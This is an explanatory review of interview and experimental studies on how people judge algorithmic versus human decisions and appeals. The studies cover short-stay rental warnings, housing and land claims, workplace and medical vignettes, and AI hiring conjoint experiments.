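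Other participants preferred the machine. "You go for accuracy when your life is at stake," said one American about diagnosing strokes. A Finn remarked that a good explanation is little consolation "if you're already in a casket". An American saw no need to explain a fine for running a red light, and a German saw no need for a human judge if a clear photograph showed a car in a no-parking zone. Another German had stopped doubting such technology after their father survived an operation partly carried out by a robot. Participants' preferences depended on whether a decision called for judgment, how much harm a mistake could do and whether there would be another chance. They thought humans were better at negotiating and making subjective judgments, but had mixed views on whether humans were better than AI at explaining decisions or giving people a chance to challenge them.

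In 2019, most participants had little everyday experience of the kinds of system they discussed, and they expected AI to follow rigid criteria. Their doubts that a machine could weigh unusual circumstances may therefore now be more outdated than their wish for somebody to weigh them.

### A warning letter from the city

*Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) is an interview study about appeals. In the summer of 2023, the researchers interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to short-stay guests, speaking to them by video for about an hour each. Nine were in the Netherlands, seven in Spain and the rest elsewhere in Europe or in North America.

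Each host read a mock letter with their own name and address and their city's logo. According to the letter, the city had found that the host was illegally renting out the home to tourists. It gave a first warning, mentioned a penalty of up to €21,750, and allowed six weeks to object by telephone. It also disclosed that the city used an AI system to detect and investigate such cases.

The researchers used a system that the city of Amsterdam had planned. When a neighbour or a rental platform reports an address, a random forest (a model that combines the results of many decision trees) estimates the probability that the rental is illegal. Civil servants then decide whether to investigate. The pandemic delayed the project, and the system had still not been deployed in January 2024, so the hosts could only imagine what they would do. But all of them had rented out a home in a place where the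 authorities look for illegal rentals, so they could imagine receiving such a letter more easily than most people.

All 21 hosts most wanted to know why the city had singled them out. An information sheet listed the features that had raised the risk score, such as "Street code +3.87" and "Anonymous reporter yes/no +2.5". The hosts found this of little use because they could not learn from it what they had done wrong or how to fix it. One said, "Tell me the things I have actually missed." Those who knew little about AI mostly did not care how the model worked. Some hosts began to question the system when they imagined that they had never rented out the home, since that would be hard to prove.

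The hosts generally did not mind the city using software for the original decision, but they preferred a human reviewer for the appeal. They believed an AI reviewer would be unable to change the result. They also thought a human could answer less common questions and deal with cases where it is unclear how the rules apply.

These reasons are practical, and some of them do not require a human. A city could give software the power to change a result, or deny an official that power.

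The hosts also generally wanted the reviewer to be cooperative and empathetic, and many stressed that both sides should be trying to find a solution. One host did not want a "nameless bureaucrat who doesn't really deal with my issue". Another wanted "to be heard before being given a warning". Yurrita and colleagues interpret these remarks as a wish to feel understood. The mock letter may have strengthened this wish, because in it the city invited the host to explain "this violation", as if it had already decided that the host was guilty. The hosts might have talked less about being heard if the city had asked in the letter whether it had made a mistake.

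Many hosts added that the reviewer should be an expert in AI. This is odd, given that many of them showed little interest in the model, unless they wanted the reviewer to understand it for them. They would not have been satisfied with a kind reviewer who always accepted the score.

A few hosts saw contesting the decision as a fight. The city has more power than the person objecting and knows more about the system and its own procedures, especially if that person has moved there from abroad. Someone who sees the reviewer as an opponent has reason to be wary of the reviewer's sympathy. Many hosts asked for an independent third party, such as a watchdog. One described this as "someone who is equally informed but who did not build the system". The third party would understand the law and data science, know about similar cases, and ask questions on the host's behalf.

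Most hosts would start by sorting out their own case, but they thought a group had a better chance of challenging the system itself. One imagined forming a consortium if other people received the same letter, and another imagined "a very interesting, small nerdy rebellion against the AI system". Members could compare cases to find errors that the system kept making. They could also give emotional and practical help to people with nobody else to turn to, so some of the understanding people hope for from a reviewer might come from others who have had the same letter.

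The hosts agreed that correcting the AI's mistakes was not their responsibility. They valued the right to appeal, but thought it unfair that an innocent person should have to collect evidence and work out what the city had done. A few wanted compensation for the wasted time. One host wanted the city's employees to contest the AI's result "before they send you the letter". Another proposed that the city should contact the person before issuing any warning, discuss why it suspected them, and, if the suspicion was wrong, stop the system from flagging them again.

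On this view, even the most considerate reviewer gets involved too late. An innocent host who has spent three evenings looking for old bookings may appreciate a sympathetic official, but would rather not have had to search. Many public bodies would find it hard to telephone everyone before sending a warning because they have limited staff, though a call that stops a mistaken warning also avoids an appeal.

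The interviews cover a narrow group. Every host had at least a bachelor's degree and was used to digital services, and the researchers recruited some through personal contacts and posters at their own university. They chose equal numbers of people with low, medium and high knowledge of AI, which helped them collect a range of views but does not reflect the population. A warning about rental income is also a smaller threat than losing the money to pay one's own rent.

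### Applicants with real cases

Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, talked to people with more at stake. Near Chennai in southern India, they met 20 applicants, most of them women, from the Irula, an Indigenous community. Families there need a patta, a free land deed, before they can build a house with government support. In the Boston area, they interviewed six people who had applied for housing assistance or were trying to keep it. They also spoke to lawyers, officials, case managers and workers from a non-governmental organisation (NGO).

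None of these authorities used an algorithm for the decisions studied, so the study provides no evidence about whether people prefer humans to machines. But it shows what dealing with human decision-makers can be like. Officials near Chennai asked for bribes, claimed never to have received applications, or forgot about them. Villagers said that an elected leader had moved them down the list for houses because they had not supported him. In the Boston area, a woman who had been asking about her place on a waiting list for about ten years learned on one visit that her name was no longer on it. The staff told her only, "It's not here. Reapply."

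An appeal can itself be humiliating. Karusala and colleagues observe that it may become an examination of a person's character, behaviour and worthiness. They also found people who dreaded appealing. Several Irula women did not want to meet officials alone because, unlike educated people, they "can't speak well or courageously". A woman from El Salvador did not want to contest a refusal in Massachusetts because she was grateful to be in the country and did not want to cause trouble.

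Help from somebody on their side got people through. Karusala and colleagues call this accompaniment, a term they take from Paul Farmer, a physician and anthropologist who worked in Haiti and the United States. Farmer meant continuous medical care, solidarity, and help with the circumstances of an illness, such as lack of money. The helper learns from the person being helped instead of assuming to know best, and continues until that person considers the task finished.

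Near Chennai, the helpers were NGO coordinators who were Irula themselves. They assembled applications, went with people to meetings and told them to keep copies. At each follow-up they asked the official to sign and date the copy, so nobody could later deny receiving it. In the Boston area, case managers explained the options in plain language and sometimes asked a friend the client trusted to explain them again. Lawyers knew which facts the housing authority would accept as a legal defence, and they coached clients to answer briefly and avoid outbursts because a hearing officer might find an angry person less credible.

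The woman from El Salvador had a case manager and won her appeal. When the researchers asked if she knew why the authority had refused her, she said, "I still don't understand actually why we were denied." Whatever explanation the authority gave had helped her little, but her case manager understood it and helped her a great deal. Despite winning, she said she would not appeal again because she did not want to bother anybody.

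The applicant whose name had disappeared from the waiting list later faced losing a housing voucher, which helps pay rent. She came to accept that she had no legal defence, but still thought an advocate would have helped her at the intimidating hearing. Even without the voucher, she said, "I would've at least left with my dignity and my self worth."

This is the closest anyone in these studies came to saying that support matters even if it cannot change the result, which is what the standing account predicts. But she was looking back on a hearing, and may have felt at the time that a good advocate could save the voucher. She also expected to get her dignity from the person beside her rather than from the reviewer.

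An advocate can openly take the applicant's side and stay for months, whereas a reviewer has to be fair to both sides, may have to refuse the request, and usually meets the applicant only once or twice. For some people, then, an advocate may satisfy the wish for a caring human better than any improvement in the reviewer's manners could. But applicants still need a good reviewer, because an advocate has no power to restore a benefit, and an official's rudeness still hurts when an advocate is present.

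Most of this help also improved people's chances of success, so they may have been grateful partly for the land or the flat. The interviews do not show how much of their gratitude was for the help itself. Access to help was also uneven. The coordinators near Chennai could go door to door in a few villages, but advisers in the Boston area often did not reach people in time, and most legal services focused on people who already had a home.

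Officials can do some of this work too. One housing authority employee waited a couple of extra days before sending refusals to people in homeless shelters, because they did not check their mail regularly. She also used an online translator for letters to people who she knew did not speak English. She did not have to do either, and applicants dealing with a colleague might have missed the deadline.

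### Respect, compassion, influence and competence

People gave four kinds of reasons for wanting a human reviewer. Many of their wishes do not depend entirely on the reviewer, so the table also lists other ways to meet them.

| | What people said they wanted | Other ways to provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Respect | To be heard before a warning; not to be a percentage or deal with a "nameless bureaucrat" | A call or letter before the decision; an advocate at the hearing |
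| Compassion | An empathetic listener; leniency after a catastrophe | Comfort from an advocate or fellow claimants; hardship exceptions in the rules |
| Influence | A reviewer who can change the result; room to negotiate; a second person to try | A third party who argues the case; collective action |
| Competence | Someone who can handle grey areas and unusual questions, and who understands the AI | An independent technical expert; checks before the city sends a letter; better software |

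The respect group fits the standing account of why people value a procedure, the influence group fits the control account, and the competence group mostly fits the error-correction account. The compassion group doesn't fit any of these accounts. People may want compassion for comfort, or because they expect a reviewer who feels for them to be more lenient, in which case it is a means of influence.

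Many statements fit more than one group. The host who wanted "to be heard before being given a warning" may have felt insulted by the order of events, hoped to talk the city out of the warning, or known of a licence that the city had overlooked. "Grey areas" could mean cases that require skilled judgment, or cases where a host could push for a favourable reading of the rules. The wish for a cooperative reviewer who looks for a solution is both a wish for courtesy and a hope for a better result. Anyone who counts such remarks as evidence for a single motive has to decide what the speaker meant, and often the speaker may not have distinguished the motives.

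The setting may affect the reasons people give for wanting a human reviewer. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025) compares the rental case with research on bank loans. In both, people wanted a human to consider their individual circumstances. With loans they connected this to compassion and empathy, while with the city they saw it as part of an official's job, which includes discretion in applying a policy. People also liked getting a quick automated answer about a loan, even a refusal, because they could then try another bank, an option residents don't have with a city council.

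The contrast is plausible but uncertain. The loan study used brief scenarios with people recruited online, whereas the rental hosts talked for an hour, so the different methods may partly explain the contrast. The hosts also asked for empathy, even though they were dealing with a city.

People's wishes can also conflict. Yurrita, Draws and Balayn describe a tension between human involvement and quick decisions, and another between attention to personal circumstances and consistency. The second tension is also the difficulty with mercy. People who are asked about one feature at a time can easily want everything, so Woodruff and colleagues made their participants choose between accuracy and explanation.

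### Stated reasons and real ones

Interviews are good for discovering reasons that researchers had not thought of. Few people designing an appeal form would have expected decision subjects to ask for a consortium, or for compensation for their wasted evenings. But interviews with 21 or 60 people chosen for variety cannot show how common a wish is. Yurrita and colleagues report the rental interviews with words such as "a few", "many" and "generally", which describe the people they spoke to. If two-thirds of the hosts had asked for an empathetic reviewer, it would not follow that two-thirds of all tenants want one. Nor would it follow that the other hosts were indifferent, since they may not have thought of it during the interview.

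It is also hard to know whether people's stated reasons are their real ones. People who want both respect and a chance to persuade an official may mention only respect because it sounds better. Others may feel uneasy about a machine and look for a reason only when asked. The workshop participants who liked being able to ring again for a second answer were unusually candid, but nobody knows how many others thought the same. Karusala and colleagues cite research by Lyons's group that links the preference for human review to hopes of dialogue and influence.

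Researchers can turn what people say into predictions and test them on larger groups. For example, *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction* (2026) cites the study by Binns and colleagues, among others, and predicts that applicants will value an independent audit for bias less than human involvement or an appeal, because an audit checks the system as a whole and doesn't give any individual a hearing.

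*Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 223 people, which was designed using interviews with 21 holiday-rental hosts. The participants read about a city that looked for illegal rentals using either software alone or software and a human together. They then rated the decision-maker's ability, benevolence (goodwill towards the people affected) and integrity, and the fairness of the whole process.

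Adding a human raised ratings of ability and benevolence and, in an unplanned analysis, of integrity. So people associated a human with goodwill, as the interviews suggest. But the statistical analysis linked the human's effect on perceived fairness to ability and integrity, not benevolence. People seem to have found the process fairer because they thought a human made it more capable and more principled.

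This is a reason not to take the interviews' talk of empathy as a full explanation of why people want a human, but it is weaker evidence that empathy does not matter. The researchers varied who decided but did not separately vary the decision-maker's goodwill, so they could not isolate its effect. People may also judge a process fair without wanting to go through it, or while still wanting a kind word. The human in the experiment helped make the original decision rather than reviewing an appeal. None of the 223 participants had to ring that person and explain themselves, which is when a reviewer's kindness or contempt would have affected them.

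## Experiments comparing how respectful human and automated decisions feel

People in interviews complained of being reduced to a percentage, but they seldom had a matching human decision to compare with the machine's. Experimenters make this comparison by keeping the decision the same and changing only who makes it. Most have studied initial decisions, such as a refused promotion, rather than appeals. Their results are mainly about who decides, with much less evidence about how people want the decider to treat them.

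### The same decision from a person or a program

In a vignette experiment, participants read a short story and imagine themselves in it. In one about the tenant, everyone would read that the council had compared their payroll and bank records and stopped their rent money. A random half would read that an official had made the decision, and the other half that software had. All of them would then rate how much dignity the decision-maker had shown them. The stories would differ only in who made the decision, so any difference between the groups' ratings would be due to that or to chance.

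Researchers often report the size of such a difference as *d*, the gap between the two average ratings divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual ratings vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If *d* is 0.5 in favour of the official, a randomly chosen reader of the official's version will give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the software's version about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the phrase made no difference.

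The main weakness of the method is that the vignette usually doesn't describe how the decision-maker treated participants, so they have to imagine it. "An official" may bring to mind a conversation with somebody who listens and might reconsider, while "software" may bring to mind a form letter. A higher rating for the official shows that people expect better treatment from a person, but not that officials treat people better or that people would still prefer the official if the software were just as considerate.

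Most of these experiments also date from 2020 to 2022, when "an algorithm" usually meant a program that scored a few facts. Participants today might imagine a program that can hold a conversation.

### Dignity in decisions at work

Bankins, Formosa and colleagues (2022), in *AI Decision Making with Dignity?*, asked 446 North American adults to imagine working for a fictitious firm. Each read up to three vignettes about hiring, training, bonuses, work allocation, promotion or dismissal. In one, the employee badly wanted a place on a training course. Either "your manager" or "an AI algorithm" analysed the employee's skills and attendance record, then either recommended them for the course or did not.

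Participants then answered four questions about respectful treatment, including whether the decision-maker had treated them with dignity, on a scale from 1 to 5. When the news was good, managers scored 3.88 on average and the algorithm 3.29. Dividing this difference by the overall standard deviation gives a *d* of about 0.5. When the news was bad, managers scored 3.06 and the algorithm 2.92, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

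Bankins and colleagues also measured dehumanisation, using statements about, for example, being treated by the decision-maker "as if I were an object". Participants rated the algorithm as clearly more dehumanising than the managers, both after good news (3.42 against 2.53) and after bad news (3.62 against 3.05).

The two measures even produced opposite rankings. Participants felt more respected when an algorithm gave them good news than when a manager gave them bad news, but they also felt more like objects. Whether researchers find that automation harms people's dignity therefore depends on which questions they ask.

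Participants' comments suggest a reason for this. About 13% of the comments on the algorithm's decisions described the treatment as neither respectful nor disrespectful, compared with 2% to 3% of those on managers' decisions. One participant thought it "impossible" for an AI to be either. Someone with this view might give the algorithm a low score for respect without feeling insulted. They might also agree that it treated them as an object, simply because a program that processes four facts about an employee does treat people that way. The dehumanisation scores may therefore combine complaints about the software with neutral descriptions of how it works.

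Many other comments were clearly complaints, often that an algorithm should not be making such a decision or that it had missed things about the participants that nobody can quantify. But participants mentioned bias more often as a fault of managers than of the algorithm. One said that people "will sometimes play favorites regardless of the data".

The outcome also affected what people thought of the evidence. The vignettes listed the same data whether the news was good or bad. After good news, about 26% of comments praised the decision for being based on data, compared with 13% after bad news. Complaints that the data were irrelevant, flawed or incomplete rose from 5% after good news to 12% after bad news. People's ratings of how a decision-maker treated them thus depend partly on whether they got what they wanted.

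### Diagnoses, kidneys and ventilators

Several of the same researchers ran a parallel study of medical decisions, *Medical AI and human dignity* (Formosa, Rogers and colleagues, 2022), which gave 478 North American adults two or three vignettes each. In each vignette, a healthcare professional or an AI app decided either whether the participant had an anxiety disorder, skin cancer or macular deterioration (an eye disease), or whether the participant would get a kidney or a ventilator. The study used the same scales for respect and dehumanisation as the workplace study.

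The table shows how much better people rated the human than the AI in the two studies, in points on the five-point scales. An asterisk marks differences that could be due to chance.

| | More respect from the human: good news | More respect from the human: bad news | Less dehumanisation by the human: good news | Less dehumanisation by the human: bad news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel decisions | 0.59 | 0.14* | 0.89 | 0.57 |
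| Diagnoses | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Kidneys and ventilators | 0.18* | 0.26* | 0.69 | 0.51 |

Good and bad news are hard to tell apart in the diagnosis scenarios. Formosa and colleagues counted a diagnosis as good news because it explained the patient's symptoms, but one participant felt fairly treated because "they said I didn't have that disease". The kidney and ventilator scenarios are closer to the tenant's case, since a person either gets something they badly need or doesn't.

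In those vignettes, ratings of respect depended more on the result than on who decided. A refusal lowered the rating by about half a point when the human decided and slightly more when the AI did. One participant wrote, "I felt treated with dignity and respect because I got a good result". Across the whole study, participants' satisfaction with the outcome correlated with their ratings of respect at 0.64, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

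In the case where a ventilator was refused, the doctor scored 0.26 points higher than the app on respect. A rough calculation from the published standard errors puts the true difference between about zero and half a point, so the result doesn't prove that people feel equally respected by both. A larger study might have found a clear advantage for the doctor.

In their comments, participants also imagined treatment that the vignettes did not describe. One praised the human who had allocated them a kidney or ventilator because that person "showed compassion", although in the vignette the human only used medical data to decide. Few comments mentioned compassion or feelings. About 3% of all comments criticised a decision-maker's lack of emotion, while 10% called the decision-maker inappropriate for the job. But participants were asked about fairness and dignity, and might have said more about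 compassion if the questions had mentioned it.

### The human advantage after a refusal

People who appeal have usually had bad news, so it matters whether people still prefer a human decision-maker when the decision goes against them. *Thumbs Up or Down* reports eleven studies of how consumers react when a company accepts or rejects them, for example after an application. Contrary to managers' predictions, consumers reacted less positively to acceptance by an algorithm than by a human, but the difference was smaller for rejections.

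The proposed explanation is that applicants can more easily see an acceptance as a sign of their own merit when a person made the decision than when a program did. After a rejection, they can blame the decision-maker in either case, by telling themselves that the official was in a bad mood or that the program had no information about who they are.

The personnel study fits this pattern for respect, as the human advantage fell from 0.59 points after good news to 0.14 after bad news. It fits less well for dehumanisation, where an advantage of over half a point remained after bad news. In the diagnoses, the advantage in respect did not shrink at all, but this is weaker evidence because it is unclear what good news meant there.

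These results are a problem for the argument that a refused tenant needs a human mainly because a refusal by software is insulting. If they apply to her, she may feel almost as disrespected by an official who stops her rent. But she could still have good reasons to want a human review. It might succeed, and people seem to be more pleased by a favourable decision from a person than by one from a program. She might also want a hearing, which none of the refused participants in these vignettes received.

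If people cope with rejection by blaming the decision-maker, a good hearing could make a refusal harder to bear. The tenant can more easily dismiss a program that never knew about her daughter's illness than an official who listened to the whole story and still refused. This is speculation, since the studies compared who made the decision, not how well people were heard, but it is a reason not to assume that more attentive treatment always softens bad news.

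### Losing the context

*When eliminating bias isn't fair* (Newman, Fast and Harmon, 2020) tests a more specific complaint, that algorithms turn a person into numbers and lose the context that gives the numbers meaning. For example, wages from a cleaning job can look like concealed income until somebody learns that the employer kept reporting them by mistake.

Their first experiment had 199 online workers read about a company that was promoting or laying off half its staff. Those told that managers chose the people rated the decision's fairness 4.92 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.21 among those told that an algorithm did (*d* = 0.50). The gap did not differ reliably between promotions and layoffs. This result may differ from the finding that the human advantage shrinks after bad news because the participants were judging decisions about strangers, so they had no compliment to enjoy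 or rejection to explain away. With only about 50 people reading each version, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference.

Participants thought that managers and the algorithm gave similar weight to countable things such as hours worked. They thought the algorithm gave much less weight to leadership, attitude and potential (*d* = 0.66), and this belief statistically explained part of the fairness gap. They supposed that the algorithm used more factors than the managers did (about 7.5 on average, compared with 6), so they objected to the kind of information it used rather than the amount.

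Newman and colleagues then studied a real workplace, a large private university whose staff knew that personnel practices would be changing. They showed 1,654 employees a new process for deciding promotions, layoffs and pay. Either a human resources team or an algorithm ran the process, using either numbers, such as hours worked and projects completed, or qualities, such as leadership and potential for growth. Employees rated the human team only slightly higher for fairness than the algorithm, at 3.52 against 3.35 (*d* = 0.11). The choice between numbers and qualities had a slightly larger effect (*d* = 0.18), and it affected ratings of both the human team and the algorithm.

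A *d* of 0.11 means that a random reader of the human version would give the higher rating about 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. The 0.11 is probably a better guide to how much real employees mind an algorithm than the 0.50 from the first experiment, because the sample was larger and the process could have affected their own jobs. But the gap may also be smaller because the researchers listed the factors, which left employees less room to assume that an algorithm would ignore leadership and a human would not.

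Telling people that the software would consider context did not remove the difference. In another experiment, 197 students read about a performance review in which employees recorded a video to explain their achievements and difficulties. Either a manager or an algorithm would assess the video along with sales figures and other data. The students still rated the manager's review fairer (*d* = 0.39). They expected the algorithm to reduce them to a number much more than the manager would (*d* = 0.75), and to be worse at seeing how the facts fit together (*d* = 0.44).

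All these participants imagined a review, but 213 other students believed they would face a real one. The researchers told them that either human resources professionals or an algorithm would score their video interviews, and that the best performers would be shortlisted for job opportunities. The students prepared for the interviews, but the researchers asked what they thought of the process and then dismissed them without recording any. Newman and colleagues report that their laboratory experiments, including this one, supported the view that people think algorithms are less fair because algorithms rely on less complete information.

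The error-correction account partly explains the fear of losing context, because a decision-maker who misses relevant facts will make mistakes. The fear may also be about respect, as Newman and colleagues suggest that employees will probably find it disrespectful if someone denies them a promotion without considering all the relevant facts. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations, but they suggest that people would have some of the same objections to an official who looks only at the payroll entry as they have to the software, and that a council could answer some of those objections by changing what information it considers.

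### How much goodwill explains

None of these experiments measured compassion directly. The closest measure is the benevolence rating in Yurrita and colleagues' experiment on illegal holiday rentals.

On a scale from −3 to +3, participants rated benevolence at an average of −1.68 when the software decided alone and −0.49 when a civil servant decided. They therefore tended to disagree that even the civil servant meant well. The presence of a human accounted for about 18% of the variation in ratings of benevolence, 24% for integrity and 32% for ability, so people associated a human with competence even more strongly than with kindness.

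Together, ratings of ability, integrity and benevolence explained 71% of the variation in how fair participants thought the process was. With the other ratings held constant, perceived fairness was 0.42 points higher for each extra point of ability and 0.63 points higher for each extra point of integrity, but it had no statistically detectable association with benevolence.

Goodwill may still matter in ways that would not show up in this analysis. People who think an official is honest often also think the official means well, and when two ratings rise and fall together, it is hard to separate their effects statistically. Goodwill might also make an official seem more principled, in which case its effect would appear in the model as an effect of integrity.

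The case was also poorly suited to eliciting compassion, because the property owner faced only a warning. A tenant asking the council to forgive a debt might care greatly about benevolence, even if it did not make the council seem fairer to her.

### People who chose the algorithm

Bambauer and Risch, in *Worse Than Human?*, asked people to choose a decision-maker instead of rating one. They collected 3,971 usable answers from American online workers, each of whom read about a bank loan, a traffic fine, a place in a clinical trial or a coffee shop gift card. They randomly assigned the decision to a human or an algorithm, described the advantages of each, and let the participant switch. Overall, 52.2% chose the algorithm.

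This is good evidence against the idea that nearly everyone insists on a human. But the figure depends heavily on the options the researchers offered. In about half the vignettes the algorithm gave the participant a better price or a larger benefit, and in about half it was faster. The human was never cheaper or faster. When price, benefit and speed were equal and the error rates were unknown, 65% chose the human. The share was similar when the human and the algorithm both had low error rates (60%) or high ones (64%).

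Most people initially preferred a human, but many gave up that preference for a modest advantage. A better price multiplied the odds of choosing the algorithm by about 2.6. For the traffic fine, the better price meant paying $200 if the algorithm found against them, compared with $300 if a human did. If 35% would choose the algorithm on equal terms, about 58% would choose it at the better price. Greater speed multiplied the odds by about 1.6. People also tended to stay with whichever decision-maker the survey had assigned them, which suggests that many did not feel strongly about the choice.

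Choices also varied with the stakes. Averaged over the other conditions, 58% chose the algorithm for the loan, 50% for the clinical trial and 44% for the traffic fine, where a driver was contesting a ticket for failing to stop completely at a stop sign. The traffic vignette is the closest of the three to an appeal. Both the judge and the program would review written information without a hearing, so the 56% who chose the judge would not have got to speak to anyone. They may have expected a judge to understand that most drivers don't stop completely, or to be more lenient.

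The money and the decisions were imaginary, which probably made it easier to give up a human decision-maker for a discount. Bambauer and Risch did encounter one real dispute, when they rejected the work of people who failed an attention check and more than 20 of them asked a human to override the survey software. These people had lost their payment and had little to gain from asking the software again, so their requests are weak evidence about respect. They do illustrate how someone might agree in advance to let an algorithm decide and still look for a person once the decision goes against them.

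### Separating the hearing from the judge

A few researchers have varied the decision-maker and some kinds of treatment separately.

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) describes two experiments in which laypeople judged the fairness of legal proceedings before a human or an AI judge, with or without a hearing. All else equal, they thought the human judge was fairer. The gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing, and also when its decision was easier to understand. Chen and colleagues report that in some circumstances people thought proceedings before an AI judge were no less fair than those before a human judge.

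Part of the apparent preference for a human judge may therefore be a preference for a hearing. This would be surprising if a hearing mattered only because another person listens, but the error-correction account explains it easily, since a party can give evidence to a machine as well as to a person. Chen and colleagues also found that the advantage of human judges had more to do with beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than with doubts about whether the party could speak or be understood by the judge. The standing account could still explain some of the benefit, because a court that grants a hearing shows that it takes the party seriously, whether the judge is a person or a machine.

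Henning and Langenbach, in *Bridging the human-automation fairness gap*, showed 4,250 people decisions by public authorities in three scenarios, with different kinds of reasons. Giving reasons made the decisions seem fairer, whether a human or a machine had decided. This evidence concerns informational justice and suggests that a council could improve how people see its decisions without replacing the software.

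Other experiments combined people with software. Newman and colleagues told 189 participants about a company that was setting its employees' bonuses. Participants thought the process was fairer when a human team decided and could consult an algorithm than when an algorithm decided and the team could adjust its figures by up to 10%. Yurrita and colleagues mention two earlier experiments in which adding a person who only supervised the software made no significant difference to perceived fairness. They suspect the civil servant in their own experiment made a difference because the vignette gave that person the final decision.

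The largest recent test supports the importance of final authority. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 7,651 participants on sentencing, bail and arbitration. Participants again thought an algorithm less fair than a human judge, so the gap has persisted since the early 2020s. It disappeared when a human consulted the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. Worryingly, this happened even if the human barely examined the case. The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among others.

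A council could therefore make its decisions seem fairer by having an official sign them off after a glance at the score. The tenant would get no hearing, no better explanation and hardly any protection against a false payroll entry. If fairness ratings rise anyway, they are a poor measure of how well the council treats her. They may show only that people expect a human with authority to use it properly, and people could stop expecting this once they find out how little the official read.

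None of these experiments varied courtesy or concern for the person's hardship, the parts of treatment closest to dignity and compassion. In a simple experiment that did, all participants would read a letter saying that the council had stopped their rent money, with the same reason given each time. The letter would be either curt or considerate, and written by either an official or a program. If people care mainly about the treatment itself, the considerate letter should help about equally whoever wrote it. If consideration counts only when it comes from a person, it should help much more in the official's letter. If participants merely assume that officials are kinder than programs, the official's advantage should shrink once they read the letter.

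## Experiments on appeals: do people want respect, influence or fewer errors?

A smaller group of studies is about appeals rather than first decisions. Researchers have varied whether people can appeal, who reviews the decision, whether people can add information and, in one study, how often the software makes mistakes.

### How a conjoint experiment measures one feature

Suppose the tenant is now looking for a job. If researchers asked her whether she wanted to be able to appeal against a rejection, or wanted a human decision-maker, a full explanation or fewer errors, she would probably say yes to each. In a conjoint experiment, she has to choose between two hiring systems, each with a random combination of features, by picking the one she would rather face. Then she gets another pair.

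Chuyao Wang, Patrick Sturgis and Daniel de Kadt used this method in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction*. They recruited 1,919 American job seekers online and gave each one eight choices between two hiring systems, for a total of 30,704 system descriptions. About half the descriptions included an appeal. Participants chose 57.9% of the systems with an appeal and 42.3% of those without one. Because the features were random, the two groups of systems were otherwise alike on average, so the appeal must account for the difference of 15.6 percentage points. Researchers call this difference the average marginal component effect and write it as 0.156, on a probability scale from 0 to 1.

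The average effect of 0.156 depends on how strongly people feel about appeals as well as on how many want one, so we can't infer from it what share of people want an appeal. Suppose three in ten job seekers always choose a system with an appeal, while the other seven mildly dislike appeals and avoid them only when the systems are otherwise equal. The average effect would be positive, even though most people would prefer not to have an appeal.

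### What job seekers chose

The hiring systems differed in six ways. AI either decided alone, screened applicants before a human chose among those who passed, or made suggestions to a human who decided. The system wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. The systems also varied in whether they offered an explanation, an opt-out (the option to request a human evaluation from the start), an appeal (a human re-review after a rejection) and an independent audit for bias.

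| Change to the hiring system | Effect on the probability of being chosen |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +0.287 |
| AI screens and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +0.257 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | +0.285 |
| Appeal | +0.156 |
| Opt-out | +0.129 |
| Explanation | +0.128 |
| Independent bias audit | +0.068 |

Across the two arrangements with a human, human involvement raised the probability by 0.272. Cutting errors by 20 percentage points had a similar effect, and the difference could be due to chance. Participants cared about who decided about as much as they cared about performance. Three-quarters of them said that an AI system had evaluated them before, and this group preferred a human about as strongly as the others did.

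As in most of the vignette experiments, participants had to imagine how the human would behave, and none of the features was about courtesy or concern. The large effect of human involvement is therefore evidence about whether it matters who decides, and the effects of the appeal and the opt-out are evidence about whether it matters what options an applicant has.

### One choice, worked through

Wang and colleagues show one of the pairs as it appeared on screen. In System A, AI decides alone, gives no explanation and wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants. In System B, AI makes suggestions to a human who decides, applicants get a meaningful explanation, and the system wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants. Both offer an opt-out and an appeal, and neither has a bias audit.

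The features that A and B share cancel out. If the effects of the others simply add up, the share of people who choose B should be about

0.5 + (0.287 + 0.128) − 0.285 = 0.63.

So B should win by 63% to 37%, even though it mistakenly rejects 300 of every 1,000 qualified applicants and A rejects 100. If B gave no explanation either, the choice would be almost exactly even. This is a rough prediction, because features may count for more or less in particular combinations. Wang and colleagues also warn that the gaps between effects do not measure how much of one feature people would give up to get another.

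Many participants would apparently accept a worse chance of a correct decision in return for a human and an explanation. If they believed the error rates, this is evidence against the idea that people want humans only to reduce mistakes. But a participant who thought no human would turn away 30% of good applicants may have chosen B because they believed it was more accurate.

### Does an appeal become more valuable when errors are common?

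The error-correction account predicts that people will value an appeal in proportion to the number of errors it corrects. If reviewers corrected half of all wrongful rejections, the appeal would help 5 out of 100 qualified applicants when the system wrongly rejected 10 of them, and 15 when it wrongly rejected 30. Anyone who wanted the appeal only to correct errors should value it three times as much in the second case.

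The expected increase can be estimated from the choices. Cutting errors by 20 percentage points was worth 0.285, or about 0.014 per point. At that rate, an appeal that rescues 5 applicants in 100 should be worth about 0.07, and one that rescues 15 about 0.21. The expected increase is therefore about 0.14, compared with an actual increase of 0.001.

An increase so close to zero might be due to chance. A small study can easily miss a large change, so failing to find one is not evidence that it doesn't exist. Wang and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test. Before they looked at the data, they decided that a change of up to 0.05 in either direction would be too small to matter. For each feature, they then calculated a 90% confidence interval, the range of changes reasonably compatible with the data. If the whole interval lay between −0.05 and +0.05, they concluded that any real change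 was negligible.

| Feature | Change in its value as errors rise from 10% to 30% | 90% confidence interval | Within ±0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | +0.001 | −0.020 to +0.022 | Yes |
| Opt-out | +0.005 | −0.016 to +0.026 | Yes |
| Explanation | +0.010 | −0.011 to +0.030 | Yes |
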